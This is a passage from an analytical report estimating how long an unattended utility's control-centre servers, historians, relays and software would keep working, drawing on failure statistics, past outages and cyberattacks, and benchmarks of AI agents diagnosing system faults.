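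1/50,000 + 1/100,000 + 1/200,000 = 0.000035 per hour

The cooling loop fails once every 3.3 years on average. If staff repair each failure in eight hours, the servers lose cooling for about 2.5 hours a year. Without repairs, the first failure is permanent, and the loop has a 22% chance of lasting five years.

The servers could also share a firmware fault like the one that appears in Cisco's built-in disk after about 3.2 years of operation. The table assumes a purely illustrative 5% chance that both servers have a fault that appears after the same operating time as Cisco's.

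| Case, with no repairs | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server, p = 8.3% | 91.7% | 77.1% | 64.8% |
| Independent pair, p = 3.9% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Independent pair, p = 8.3% | 99.3% | 94.8% | 87.6% |
| Same pair, 5% chance of a shared firmware fault | 99.3% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| Same pair, one shared cooling loop | 73.1% | 37.8% | 18.9% |
| Same pair, two cooling loops, either sufficient | 92.4% | 60.5% | 33.8% |

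Cooling matters far more than the servers in this example. The cooling rows are probably too pessimistic for a small control centre, because the figures describe liquid cooling for very large computers. A few servers in a cool building might keep running without cooling, perhaps by slowing down. In a hot climate, the same room could overheat within hours.

The independent rows are probably too optimistic for a whole control centre, which needs several pairs to work at once. If it depends on ten pairs, including SCADA servers, firewalls, network switches and directory servers, and each device has a failure rate of 8.3% a year, the chance that all ten pairs still work is 93% after one year, 58% after three and 27% after five. At 3.9%, the chance is 72% after five years. The calculation also assumes that the second device in a pair always takes over correctly, which didn't happen with a pair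 of network switches described in NERC's lessons.

Repair is the main reason redundancy works so well today. If staff replace a failed server within three days, the pair fails only if the second server breaks before then. If each server has an 8.3% chance of failing in a year, the chance of this is about 1 in 8,000 a year. Without repair, the chance that both fail in the first year is about 1 in 145, and the yearly chance rises after that because more pairs have already lost one server.

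An AI agent could watch for early signs of failure. Disks record their own condition, and Amer and Long tested how well a statistical model could predict failures from these records. Given one disk that failed within 90 days and one that didn't, the model ranked the failing disk as riskier 83% of the time. An agent could then copy the data to a healthier disk, though it would eventually run out of healthy disks.

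### How a historian fails

A historian can fail even if its hardware works. It receives readings from a collector, a program that usually runs close to the SCADA server or the PLCs. The historian leaves out values that add little to the trend and writes the rest to archive files. When one file fills, it starts another, and a scheduled job may move old files elsewhere to free space. If the connection breaks, the collector buffers readings and sends them later.

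| Fault | What happens | Records lost |
|---|---|---|
| Disk full | The historian stops writing or overwrites old files, depending on its settings | New records or the oldest ones |
| Archive rotation stops | No empty file is available when the current one fills up | New records, once any queue is full |
| Licence lapses | Recording stops or users lose access, depending on the product | New records, or none |
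| Collector's password or certificate expires | The collector can't connect | New records, once the buffer is full |
| Buffer overflows | The collector discards readings | Part of the period when the connection was down |

The time until a disk or buffer fills up is the free space divided by the rate of new data. Suppose a historian stores 1,000 values a second at 20 bytes each, or 1.7 GB a day. With 2 TB free, the disk would fill in 3.2 years. If the collector lost its connection, a 50 GB buffer would fill in 29 days. A storm could shorten both times, because fewer values can be omitted when readings change quickly.

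An AI agent could prevent most of these faults by deleting old files, renewing a password or restarting the rotation. Even a simple script could delete the oldest files when space runs low. But a stopped historian is easy to overlook because the operators' screens still show current readings from SCADA. A useful check would be to query the historian for a value from the last few minutes.

Historians also need more disks than most control-centre servers do. At Backblaze's 2025 failure rate, an eight-disk array that can lose one disk without losing data has a 9% chance of data loss within five years if no disks are replaced. If the array can lose two disks, the chance falls to 1.2%. Amer and Long found that, in a simulated array, the choice of disk model could change the risk of data loss by a factor of about 10,000.

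The utility usually loses its historical operating data. Engineers can no longer compare a pump's vibration with last year's or reconstruct the hours before a fault. Emissions reports and billing between companies may also depend on the missing data.

Some functions that affect operations also need a historian. Demand forecasts use past readings and slowly become less accurate as the data ages. Some power stations have optimisation software that reads recent averages from the historian and suggests new set points or sends them to the control system. If the averages stop, the PLCs normally keep the last set points, and the plant runs less efficiently. A historian that shares a disk with the SCADA software can also disrupt control directly, because its archives can fill the space SCADA needs.

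The historian matters more to an AI agent outside the control network. Many companies place a copy of the historian at the border with the office network so that outsiders can read plant data without connecting to the control system. An agent that relies only on this copy can no longer see the plant when the copy stops, even if local operators still can.

### Protection relays and PLCs

Protection relays and PLCs should outlast most of the equipment in the control centre. However, NIST and Carlson and colleagues give service lives of 10 years or more based on what engineers expect, and these figures don't show what share of devices still works at each age. NERC's misoperation rate doesn't show this either, because it measures wrong actions per operation rather than broken relays per year, and wrong settings cause many of the wrong actions.

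Relays and most PLCs should last a long time because they have no spinning disks or fans, and their makers design them for heat and electrical noise that would damage an office server. Their power supplies still age, and some older PLCs need a small battery to keep the control program in memory when the power is off. If that battery is flat, a power cut erases the program, and the machine can't run until somebody loads a copy. An AI agent might do this over the network if it had the right file and the PLC still accepted a connection.

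Many relays test themselves and raise an alarm if they find an internal fault, but at an unattended utility nobody would replace the faulty relay. Backup relays would then have to respond to the next short circuit on that line, and they may act more slowly and disconnect a larger area. A failed PLC often has an immediate effect, because its control loop stops and the machine may shut down. A utility with thousands of these devices will lose some every year. Each failure affects one line or machine at first, whereas losing both SCADA servers removes the operators' view of the whole grid at once.

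## Cases in which administrators, vendors or network links were absent

Failure rates for servers and control centres come from staffed sites, so any figure for an unattended site is an extrapolation. A few events have served as natural experiments by removing some of the staff, the manufacturer's support or the network links that a system normally depends on. Some people stayed at work in every case, and the outcome depended heavily on what they did.

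### Government websites in the 2018–19 shutdown

On 22 December 2018, parts of the US government closed for 35 days because Congress hadn't approved their budgets. Agencies sent many employees home, but their web servers kept serving the same pages. Some of the servers' certificates then expired because nobody was there to replace them.

SecurityWeek reported that Netcraft, a British internet services company, had counted more than 80 government domains with expired certificates in the second week of January and more than 130 by the 26th day of the shutdown. The domains belonged to NASA, the Department of Justice, the White House and many other bodies.

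Some of these sites remained usable because a browser normally lets visitors continue past its warning about an expired certificate. The owners of other sites had instructed browsers to refuse any connection with a certificate error. One of these, manufacturing.gov, became unreachable when its certificate expired on 14 January. Several of the government's remote-access services also had expired certificates.

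The 130 certificates lapsed over 26 days, or five a day. Certificates at the time typically lasted one or two years, so if their end dates were evenly spread, that rate would imply that absent staff were responsible for renewing roughly 1,800 to 3,700 certificates. The rate seems to have risen, from about four a day up to 10 January to about eight a day over the next six days. If agencies normally renewed a week or two early, their certificates would still have had some time left when the staff went home, which would produce such a rise. Netcraft may also have searched more thoroughly the second time.

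The estimate is probably too high, because some certificates would have lapsed anyway. FCW's *Dot-gov site security erodes during shutdown* (2019) reports that the Justice Department's certificate expired on 17 December, five days before the shutdown began. Netcraft (2019) mentions that a certificate at Berkeley Lab, a research laboratory the shutdown didn't affect, expired on 8 January and still hadn't been replaced two days later. Without a count from an ordinary month, it is impossible to tell how many of the 130 lapses the shutdown caused.

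Automatic renewal probably explains why most government sites had no trouble. Fisher and McMillion, in *Tracing Soon-to-Expire Federal .gov Certificates with CT Monitors*, searched public logs of more than a billion certificates for government certificates due to expire within two months. They connected to each server and found that a significant number already had a new certificate. They conclude that the sites with expired certificates renew by hand or need somebody to pay. Their employer, Cloudflare, offers automatic renewal and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound because a renewal program that needs neither a person nor a payment keeps working when staff are sent home.

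Fisher and McMillion also found more sites with faulty certificate settings than they expected. Two of them loaded normally only because the browser had saved a missing part of the certificate chain during earlier browsing. When one of the researchers cleared the browser's history, neither site would load. The same kind of fault could go unnoticed in a control system for years and then cause a failure when somebody replaced a computer.

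The next long shutdown ran from 1 October to 12 November 2025, according to *Enforcement Discretion Notices* from ASTP/ONC, the US health department's technology office. The Homeland Security Digital Library puts the number of employees sent home at about 750,000. Counts like Netcraft's are hard to find for this shutdown, so it provides little evidence of whether agencies had since automated their renewals. The shutdown lasted 43 days, long enough for about 11% of certificates with a 398-day lifetime to expire. If staff renewed 47-day certificates by hand on the last day, 91% of them would expire during a shutdown of that length.

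### Wind turbines cut off from their manufacturer

On 24 February 2022, around the time Russian troops invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disrupted KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the US company Viasat. About 30,000 satellite terminals across Europe lost service, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022). The German wind turbine manufacturer Enercon used the service to monitor machines it maintains for their owners. It largely lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 GW.

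The turbines kept generating in automatic mode, according to a statement from Enercon carried by Evwind. In this mode, a controller inside each turbine measures the wind, turns the rotor to face it, adjusts the angle of the blades and stops the machine if a reading is out of range, all without a satellite link. Enercon could no longer detect faults from its offices or restart a stopped turbine without a visit.

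This case shows what happens when the manufacturer can't monitor its turbines but the owners and grid operators still can. Euronews (2022) quotes Germany's federal cybersecurity agency as expecting no effect on grid stability because the grid operators had other communication links. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* adds that grid operators could still reduce the turbines' output if needed, and that Enercon asked owners to report faults themselves.

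Restoring the satellite link took a lot of physical work. The attack had damaged hardware in the turbines, so Enercon had to obtain many satellite modems and send crews to install them. Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* reports that crews were working around the clock when 677 wind farms were back online. By 19 April, 54 days after the attack, Enercon had reconnected more than 95% of the turbines, at 1,217 wind farms, an average of about 23 wind farms a day. At an unattended site, the link would have stayed down permanently, and an AI agent in Enercon's offices couldn't have repaired it.

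Enercon made its statement within days of the attack, before many turbines had had time to develop a fault. It also had an interest in reassuring its customers. If each turbine developed faults at a constant rate of one a year, and each fault stopped it until somebody acted, 14% of the turbines would stop within 54 days and 63% within a year. At four faults a year, the shares would be 45% and 98%. These rates are only illustrations, but even at the lower one, a loss of monitoring that was harmless at first would lead to a large loss of power if nobody visited the turbines for a year.

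### Polish wind farms and heat plants

The attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 cut the links between the grid operators and the wind and solar farms. Links of this kind had survived in the Enercon case. The farms kept generating, but they came fairly close to being unattended, because the substations that connect such farms to the grid normally have no staff and the attacks removed remote supervision.

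CERT Polska's first report suggests that much of the damage could not be repaired remotely. At most of the farms, the attackers loaded corrupted software into the RTU, which then restarted repeatedly. At others, they deleted the files on it. They also changed the passwords of the converter boxes that connect older cables to the network and gave the boxes a network address that no other device can reach, so someone has to visit the site to reset them. Substations of this type have a main and a backup link to the grid operator, but the backup does not help when the RTU has failed.

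At a large heat and power plant, security software automatically stopped the attackers' data-destroying program after it had started running on more than 100 computers. The software had placed decoy files on the computers and blocked the program when it began to change them. A second attempt the same day also failed. Software that reacts automatically can evidently do some of the work of an administrator on duty, at least while somebody keeps it up to date.

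A smaller heat plant is the main counterexample to the idea that local controllers keep working when all the systems above them fail. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that the attackers reached the PLCs themselves, switched them to a mode that stops their control programs, and set a password so that staff couldn't switch them back. The steam turbine stopped at about 7:00 a.m.

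The plant's staff began repairs at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the PLCs to factory settings, which removed the password, and loaded backup copies of the control programs. The interruption was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The staff at first blamed a contractor doing maintenance at the plant, and they got the plant running again before CERT Polska's investigation established that the cause was an attack.

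A PLC doesn't acquire a password through neglect, but an older one can also stop working when its memory battery runs flat. The Polish repair depended on usable backups and on people who could reach the PLCs when the network route was blocked. An AI agent might have the backups but would need another way to reset the devices. The attackers had used one controller to get into the plant and then damaged its storage. That controller never recovered, even after a factory reset.

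### Ukraine in 2015

Attackers used working control systems to cut power in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. They struck three regional distribution companies within half an hour of each other, and about 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government account that draws on interviews with the companies' staff.

From about 3:30 in the afternoon, the attackers opened circuit breakers through the companies' own control software. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017) reports that the operators could watch this on their screens but couldn't stop it. Staff at one company disabled the administrator account that the attackers were using, but the attackers continued with a second one. The staff later shut down the entire SCADA system. Another company cut off remote access, but only in time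 to save one substation.

The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers in the control centres, scheduled some backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded the companies' phone lines with calls. At the substations, they corrupted the software in the converters that pass commands to the equipment. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, points out that operators couldn't have sent commands to the substations even with working computers. It attributes the outage to the open breakers and says the operators' loss of view of the grid only delayed the repair.

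The companies restored power by sending technicians to the substations to operate the equipment by hand. E-ISAC counts at least 27 affected substations and thinks the true number is higher, while Whitehead and colleagues give more than 50. One company reported an outage of three hours. Crews restored power in less than four hours according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020), and in up to six according to Whitehead and colleagues. The laboratory also reports that a second attack, in December 2016, cut off 200 MW of demand at one transmission substation for an hour and a quarter, and that manual operation again helped restore power quickly.

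The control systems took much longer to recover than the power did. When CISA published its account on 25 February 2016, two months after the first attack, all three companies were still operating under constraints. The manufacturer of the damaged converters had been unable to repair them. A distribution company with enough field staff can therefore supply its customers for months while its control system is badly damaged.

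Neglect alone wouldn't cause a control system to send commands to open breakers, so an unattended system would be unlikely to fail in this way. But breakers also open for ordinary reasons, such as a short circuit or load shedding. An operator or an AI agent can close many of them remotely, but only if the link to the substation works. In Ukraine, an AI agent with full access to the control centre might have cut off the attackers sooner than the staff did, but once the converters had failed, it couldn't have closed any of the breakers controlled through them.

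### Comparing the cases

| Event | What was missing | What failed | What kept working | Who was still at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government websites, 2018–19 | Many administrators, for 35 days | Certificates on more than 130 domains by day 26 | Web servers | Agencies with funding, certificate authorities, network companies |
| Enercon turbines, 2022 | Manufacturer's remote monitoring, for up to 54 days at most sites | Remote fault detection and restarts | Generation | Grid operators, owners, repair crews |
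| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Grid operators' view and control | RTUs and converter boxes | Generation | Grid operators' control centres, farm owners |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Control programs in the PLCs, briefly | Steam turbine and water treatment | Heat and electricity supply to customers | Plant staff |
| Ukrainian distribution companies, 2015 | Operators' control of the breakers, then SCADA | Electricity supply, for three to six hours | Switching by hand | Operators and field crews |

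Public websites began to lose their certificates within weeks, while wind turbines kept generating for as long as their links were down. The difference could come from what was missing rather than from whether the system was an office-type service or a local controller. The websites had lost their administrators but still had their networks, and the turbines had lost a network link but still had their repair crews.

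Comparisons within a single event are more reliable. The attack on the Polish farms disabled the RTUs, but the turbines connected to the same substation kept running. In the US shutdown, both the servers and their certificates went without staff, and within five weeks the certificates were the visible problem. These comparisons support the explanation from the earlier sections that a device tends to keep working if it depends on neither an end date nor a live connection. The smaller heat plant also fits, since the turbine stopped only when the PLCs did.

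#### The people who remained

The remaining staff mattered most in the two cases where physical output stopped. At the heat plant, staff began repairing the PLCs half an hour after the turbine shut down. In Ukraine, staff reached dozens of substations within hours. Without them, both outages would probably have continued indefinitely. Remaining staff also make the systems in the successful cases look more self-sufficient than they were. Any Enercon turbine that stopped during those eight weeks had an owner who could report it and a crew that could restart it, so the total output is weak evidence of how many turbines would have run without help.

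This problem affects the shutdown less, because whoever is around can't partly renew a certificate. Even so, the certificate authorities that automatic renewal depends on were open throughout.

#### The short duration

None of the events lasted long enough to compare the lifetimes of different kinds of equipment. Based on an estimate from NERC's outage figures, a typical energy management system would have a 92% chance of running for 54 days without repairs. So most of the Enercon turbines could have run that long even if their controllers were no more durable than control-centre software. Wind turbines usually need servicing only once or twice a year, so 54 days is also too short for the effects of missed maintenance to appear.

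The 35-day shutdown is a better test of certificates, because they expire on fixed dates regardless of wear to the building around them. In a much longer shutdown, more certificates would have lapsed at a roughly predictable rate until every one renewed by hand had expired.

#### The healthy grid outside

All the energy cases happened inside a larger grid that other people were operating. In Ukraine, technicians could restore power by closing breakers because the transmission lines on the other side were still live. According to CERT Polska, the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. The attack therefore couldn't show what happens when a grid loses control of generation it needs.

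The Enercon turbines depended more directly on the grid. Most wind turbines need an outside grid to set their voltage and frequency, and they disconnect if either goes too far from normal. During those 54 days, control centres across Europe kept the frequency steady by adjusting other power stations. The calculation from NERC's frequency measurements suggests that the eastern North American grid would start to lose balance within a day if nobody dispatched its power stations. A similar failure in Europe would have disconnected many of the turbines even if their own controllers worked, and they couldn't have restarted until somebody restored the grid.

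## Unpatched software: ageing, attack and the risk of updates

The longest of those absences lasted about eight weeks. Over several years, an unattended utility would also miss hundreds of software updates. Programs that run without interruption can slowly use up memory and disk space, and attackers can exploit flaws that nobody has repaired. But many outages begin with an update or a new setting, and an unattended system would have fewer of these changes. Control-centre software probably lasts longer if it is left unchanged, but the gain is small if the system contains a certificate or licence that will soon expire.

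### How running software ages

A running program can deteriorate, even though software doesn't wear out. A common cause is a memory leak, in which a program fails to release memory it has finished using. Free memory shrinks until the program slows down, stops responding or crashes. Memory can also become fragmented, leaving the free space in pieces too small to use. Programs can also lock files and never unlock them, or accumulate rounding errors.

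The usual remedy for software ageing is a restart. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed closing a program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it in a clean state, so that a short planned interruption prevents a longer unplanned one. They recommended doing this when the server is least busy.

*A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* proves, in a mathematical model, that the failure rate settles at a constant value without leaks but rises as leaks accumulate. The earlier estimates for an unattended energy management system (EMS) assumed a constant rate, so they are too optimistic for software that leaks.

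The time until a steady memory leak uses up a server's free memory is the free memory divided by the leak rate. A server with 16 GB free and a leak of 100 MB a day would run out of memory in 160 days. Administrators who restarted it every month to install updates might never notice the leak, but the server would fail in the sixth month after they left.

Some measurements show ageing within hours or days. *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (2018) describes a program that monitored hundreds of sensors at Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory. The program's processor and memory use rose steadily over 15 days. *A Comprehensive Study on Software Aging across Android Versions and Vendors* (2020) measured how long phones ran before apps took 200 milliseconds longer to open than at the start. Where apps showed ageing, restarting software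 let phones run 87% longer on average before reaching this delay. Both studies measured gradual deterioration, not crashes, so they don't show how long control-centre software would last.

NERC's *Preventable SCADA/EMS Events* analyses 74 outages of control-centre systems between April 2012 and January 2014. It lists memory leaks, locked files and full disks among the contributing causes. Some utilities hadn't cleared their logs often enough.

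Restarting a server doesn't empty a full disk. If 50 devices with expired certificates each try to reconnect once a second, and every failed attempt adds 300 bytes to a log, the log grows by 1.3 GB a day and fills 20 GB of free space in about 15 days. An expired certificate could therefore stop a server that didn't need the certificate. A simple program that deletes the oldest logs would prevent this.

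A timer could also restart servers without any AI, but each restart is risky because the server has to reconnect to other computers, which an expired certificate can prevent. If one restart in 500 left a server stuck, monthly restarts would disable 2.4% of servers a year. It would be safer to restart the backup server first, and the main one only after a test shows the backup works.

### Attacks on unpatched software

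Software with a known security flaw works as before until a person or program exploits it. A missing patch makes the utility less secure, but the utility loses view, control or power only if an attack succeeds.

Even staffed utilities run software with known flaws. Control equipment stays in service for a long time, and NERC notes that vendors typically stop supporting older products. Utilities also hesitate to pay for a fix when they plan to replace the system soon. *Security Update* (Callis, 2024) lists the exploitation of unpatched flaws among the threats that the grid operator PJM was monitoring. Patches are only a partial defence. A patch wouldn't have stopped the attackers in Ukraine from opening breakers with an administrator account.

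The danger to an unattended utility depends on whether people elsewhere are still working. If the utility alone has lost its staff, researchers and criminals will keep finding new flaws in its software, and attackers can study published patches to work out what to exploit. AI that writes patches would help only if it could also test and install them. After a break-in, there would be no staff to cut the attacker off or load backups, as there were at the Polish heat plant.

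If people everywhere stopped working, most targeted attacks would end because nobody would choose new targets or collect ransoms. Automated attacks, including any by AI agents, could continue while the computers running them had power and a network connection. Worms, which are programs that search a network for computers with a particular flaw and copy themselves onto them, could also persist.

A worm keeps spreading if each infected computer infects more than one other, on average, before somebody cleans it or it breaks down:

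new infections per computer = infections per day × days infected

Suppose a computer infected with a worm infects another every ten days. If staff clean it after five days, it causes 0.5 new infections on average, and the worm dies out. If nobody cleans it and it stays infected for 100 days, it causes ten, and the worm spreads until few vulnerable computers remain. An old worm could therefore spread further in an abandoned network than in a maintained one.

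Some of a utility's defences would last. A computer patched against a worm stays immune to it, and a working firewall keeps blocking the same traffic. Staff who knew they were leaving could install and test current patches, then disconnect the control network from the internet. These steps would remove most of the remaining risk, but disconnecting would also cut off automatic certificate renewal and any AI agent outside the network.

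### Outages that begin with a change

Google's engineers write a report after each significant outage. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* lists the most common outage triggers in thousands of these reports from 2010 to 2017.

| Trigger | Share |
|---|---|
| New program version | 37% |
| New configuration | 31% |
| Change in users' behaviour | 9% |
| Data-processing pipeline | 6% |
| Change by a service provider | 5% |
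| Performance decay | 5% |
| Capacity management | 5% |
| Hardware | 2% |

New program versions and configurations triggered 68% of the Google outages studied. The figure for performance decay, the category closest to ageing, may be low because frequent updates restart programs before leaks become serious. Hardware probably ranks last because Google has so many spare computers. An unattended utility would have neither the frequent restarts nor the spare computers.

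Facebook's records come closer to an experiment, because they cover the same system with and without much work being done on it. *Fail at Scale* reports that failures to meet the company's reliability targets were much less common at weekends, although traffic was about the same. In one six-month period, the only two weeks without such failures were Christmas week and the week when employees were supposed to write reviews of each other. This pattern shows how often failures start, but not how long they would last without people, because most were minor and staff were still available to repair them.

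Other sources give lower shares. *Incidents*, a blog post about one large company, attributes about a third of the impact on customers to changes. *Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications* (2024) cites a finding that wrong configurations contributed to 16% of production incidents at Facebook. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) found that configuration errors were the leading cause in failure reports from Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. Counting wrong configurations is not quite the same as counting changes, since a configuration can be wrong for years before it causes a failure. Internet companies also change their software far more often than utilities do.

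#### Changes in control centres

Utilities have the same problem despite making fewer changes. Software failure contributed to 33 of NERC's 74 outages, inadequate testing to 29 and inadequate change management to more than half. An outage can have several causes, so these groups overlap. One utility installed a vendor's file on its working system without testing it, and data from the RTUs stalled. Others tested network changes only at the main control centre and discovered the faults at the backup centre when they needed to use it.

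The problem continued in later years. NERC identified a root cause for 135 of the EMS outages between 2018 and 2020, and attributed 49% of those 135 to management and organisation. That category includes change management, but also matters such as staffing and supervision.

An update can disable the main and backup systems together. Tripwire, a security company, describes a utility that lost automatic generation control (AGC) after installing an untested update at both of its control centres at the same time. The update had changed the length of alarm messages.

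The effects of a change can also take time to appear. NERC's *SCADA Failure Resulting in Reduced Monitoring Functionality* (2013) describes a utility whose staff changed the settings of a program that protects servers from intruders. Several days later, the program began to block core parts of the operating system. The SCADA servers froze, and staff couldn't log in even at the machines themselves. Restarting the servers helped only briefly, because the bad setting was still there. The utility moved circuits to its backup servers and sent people to important power stations and substations, and no customers lost power.

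If administrators made such a change in their last week, the servers could freeze after they left. Stopping changes several weeks before leaving would be wise, although it wouldn't catch every fault. The firewall fault introduced by a security patch took seven months to appear.

Some of these outages happened because a utility made a necessary change too late, which NERC also counts as inadequate change management. Some utilities knew their ageing EMS needed changes but delayed them until it failed. Others hadn't heard about bugs the vendor had already found at another customer's site.

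Engineers also change software and configurations to end outages. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers resolved 8.9% of incidents by returning to an earlier software version, 6.3% by undoing a configuration change and 13.0% by correcting a configuration. At Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, changes made after an incident were 4.6 times more likely than other changes to involve server configuration, according to *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026). A ban on all changes would prevent some failures but also rule out these repairs.

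### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the US security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike's program, called a sensor, runs on each customer's computer and looks for signs of an attack. The company regularly sends it data files that add new patterns to look for without changing the program itself.

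CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a sensor version released in February. A new type of detection rule had 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the rules sent on 19 July required a particular value there. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it accessed memory outside the list and Windows crashed.

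Several safeguards failed or were missing. CrowdStrike's tests had always accepted anything in the last field. Its checking program was written for a sensor that supplied 21 values, and the sensor didn't check the length of the list before reading from it. Releasing the file in stages could have revealed the fault on a small group of computers first, but CrowdStrike didn't do this.

#### Repair by hand

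CrowdStrike soon issued a corrected file, but many computers crashed again before they could download it, because the sensor starts early in Windows startup. *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*, from the US security non-profit CIS, describes a workaround that staff had to apply to each device by hand, typically by starting the computer in a restricted mode and deleting the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need a recovery key. Microsoft and CrowdStrike developed a faster method for computers in Microsoft's cloud.

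Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike's CEO Says 97% of Sensors Hit by Outage Back Online* (2024) covers the recovery in late July. On 29 July, ten days after the crash, CrowdStrike said about 99% of sensors were back online. This was close to a full recovery, since the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

The work on each computer was simple, and at 15 minutes each, staff could repair 100 computers in 25 working hours. In an empty building, the computers would stay down unless an AI agent could control them before Windows started. Many servers have remote-management hardware that can allow this, but ordinary desktop computers often lack it.

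#### The effect on power grids

The crash disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks, and CIS's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage* lists emergency call centres among the services affected. The grid had little trouble. *Lessons Learned for Responsible Use of Cloud in the Cirrus Project* (Stolworthy, Morgan and Stewart, 2024) reports that no electric utility had a physical impact and few had an IT impact. The American Public Power Association collected statements from six US grid operators that day, and all described normal grid operations. ISO New England, which runs the grid in the northeastern corner of the country, said the crash had affected some of its internal systems, which it had restored.

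A commentator at Energy Central, an industry website, argues that utilities escaped the CrowdStrike outage because they didn't allow automatic updates. North American reliability rules require them to test updates to important control systems before installing them. This probably helped, but other explanations are possible. CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024) states that the fault affected only Windows 10 and later versions, so control centres that used Linux or older versions of Windows were safe, as were those without CrowdStrike's software. Relays and PLCs don't normally run such software.

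An unattended utility would be safer with automatic updates switched off, at least on computers that operators or an AI agent need to monitor and control equipment. One bad update file from a vendor that still had staff could disable those computers permanently, and if the vendor had no staff either, new files would probably stop arriving.

The case also shows that an unchanged program can fail when it receives new data. The flaw had been in the sensor for months before the file exposed it. A control centre receives new data every few seconds, some of it from other companies. In an example from NERC, a state estimator failed because a neighbouring utility's data showed a generator producing an impossible amount of reactive power. Poor data contributed to EMS outages 39 times between 2018 and 2020.

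### How much longer a frozen system might last

Engineers call a ban on new versions and settings a freeze. Suppose an EMS fails at a rate of r per year, a share c of those failures comes from changes, and a freeze prevents all of them. The failure rate falls to r(1 − c). If the system must also stop on an end date that is equally likely to fall on any day of the coming year, the chance that it still works after t years, for t up to 1, is:

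(1 − t) × e^(−r(1 − c)t)

The table uses the rate of 0.55 outages a year calculated earlier from NERC's figures and assumes that nobody repairs a failure.

| Share of failures that a freeze prevents | Half have failed after, with no end date | Half have failed after, with one end date in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | 4.6 months |
| One-third | 23 months | 5.0 months |
| Half | 30 months | 5.2 months |
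| 68%, as at Google | 47 months | 5.5 months |

A freeze that prevents half of all failures doubles the median lifetime if there is no end date, but adds only about 19 days if one end date is enforced. Replacing an annual certificate with a ten-year one before leaving therefore helps much more than a freeze alone. Counter limits have a similar effect to end dates, although a timed restart can postpone those that count from startup.

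The lifetimes in the first column are probably too optimistic for a freeze, because leaks and worn parts would raise the failure rate over time. A freeze also doesn't prevent hardware failures. Of three SCADA losses that balancing authorities reported to NERC in 2019, two came from broken firewalls and one from a wrong firewall setting. The single SCADA loss they reported in 2020 followed a lightning strike. At most one of these four losses could have resulted from a recent change.

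Brush (2020), in *Move Fast to Unbreak Things*, argues that teams which slow down changes after an outage can make further failures more likely. One reason is that postponed changes pile up, and a large batch is harder to test than a small one. This is a good argument against a temporary freeze in a staffed company, but it is weaker where nobody will ever install the postponed changes.

The risk of updates would matter again if an AI agent took over after two years of neglect. Installing every missing update at once would be about the riskiest thing it could do. A partial freeze seems better. The agent would renew certificates, clear logs and restart programs that leak memory, but it would install an update only to fix a fault that threatens the ability to monitor or control equipment, or to close a flaw that an attacker could reach.

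## Tests of AI agents as system administrators

Much of the upkeep in a partial freeze needs no AI. A renewal program replaces certificates, a timer restarts servers that leak memory, and a short script deletes old logs. Linux can restart a crashed program within a second. These tools repeat a fixed action, so they fail when that action doesn't fit the fault. A renewal program can't diagnose why a certificate authority has begun to reject its requests, and a timer can't correct a wrong setting like the one that froze a utility's SCADA servers.

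Administrators handle such exceptions today. At an unattended utility, an AI agent would have to find the failed part, explain what is wrong with it and repair it without breaking anything else. Researchers test these abilities on systems they have broken on purpose or on records of real failures. Agents sometimes repair a fault they have explained wrongly, or explain a fault correctly and then choose the wrong repair.

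### Finding and explaining a fault

The simplest tests use recorded data, so the agent can't change anything. OpenRCA contains 335 real failures with 68 GB of logs, measurements and records of how requests moved between programs. The model must name the root cause, the fault that started all the others. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), the best model originally solved about 11% of the cases. *DataTrace* (2026), published in November, reports that strong models still solve well under half of them.

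Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests whether models can find the root causes of 59 recorded incidents. A model scores zero on an incident if it misses any root cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its answers that are correct, so naming one true cause and one false one earns 50%. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 47% at $5.38 per task. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, scored 37% at $0.14 per task. Longer investigations didn't help. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 steps and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46%.

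Some correct answers are lucky guesses. *DataTrace* reports that in OpenRCA 2.0, which checks the reasoning as well as the answer, a large share of the correct answers lacked support in the evidence. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) sort the reasoning mistakes of six models into 16 types, some of which predict whether the final answer will be right. A lucky guess counts as a success in a test, but an agent that guesses will probably do worse on a system unlike those it learned from.

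### Repairing a running system

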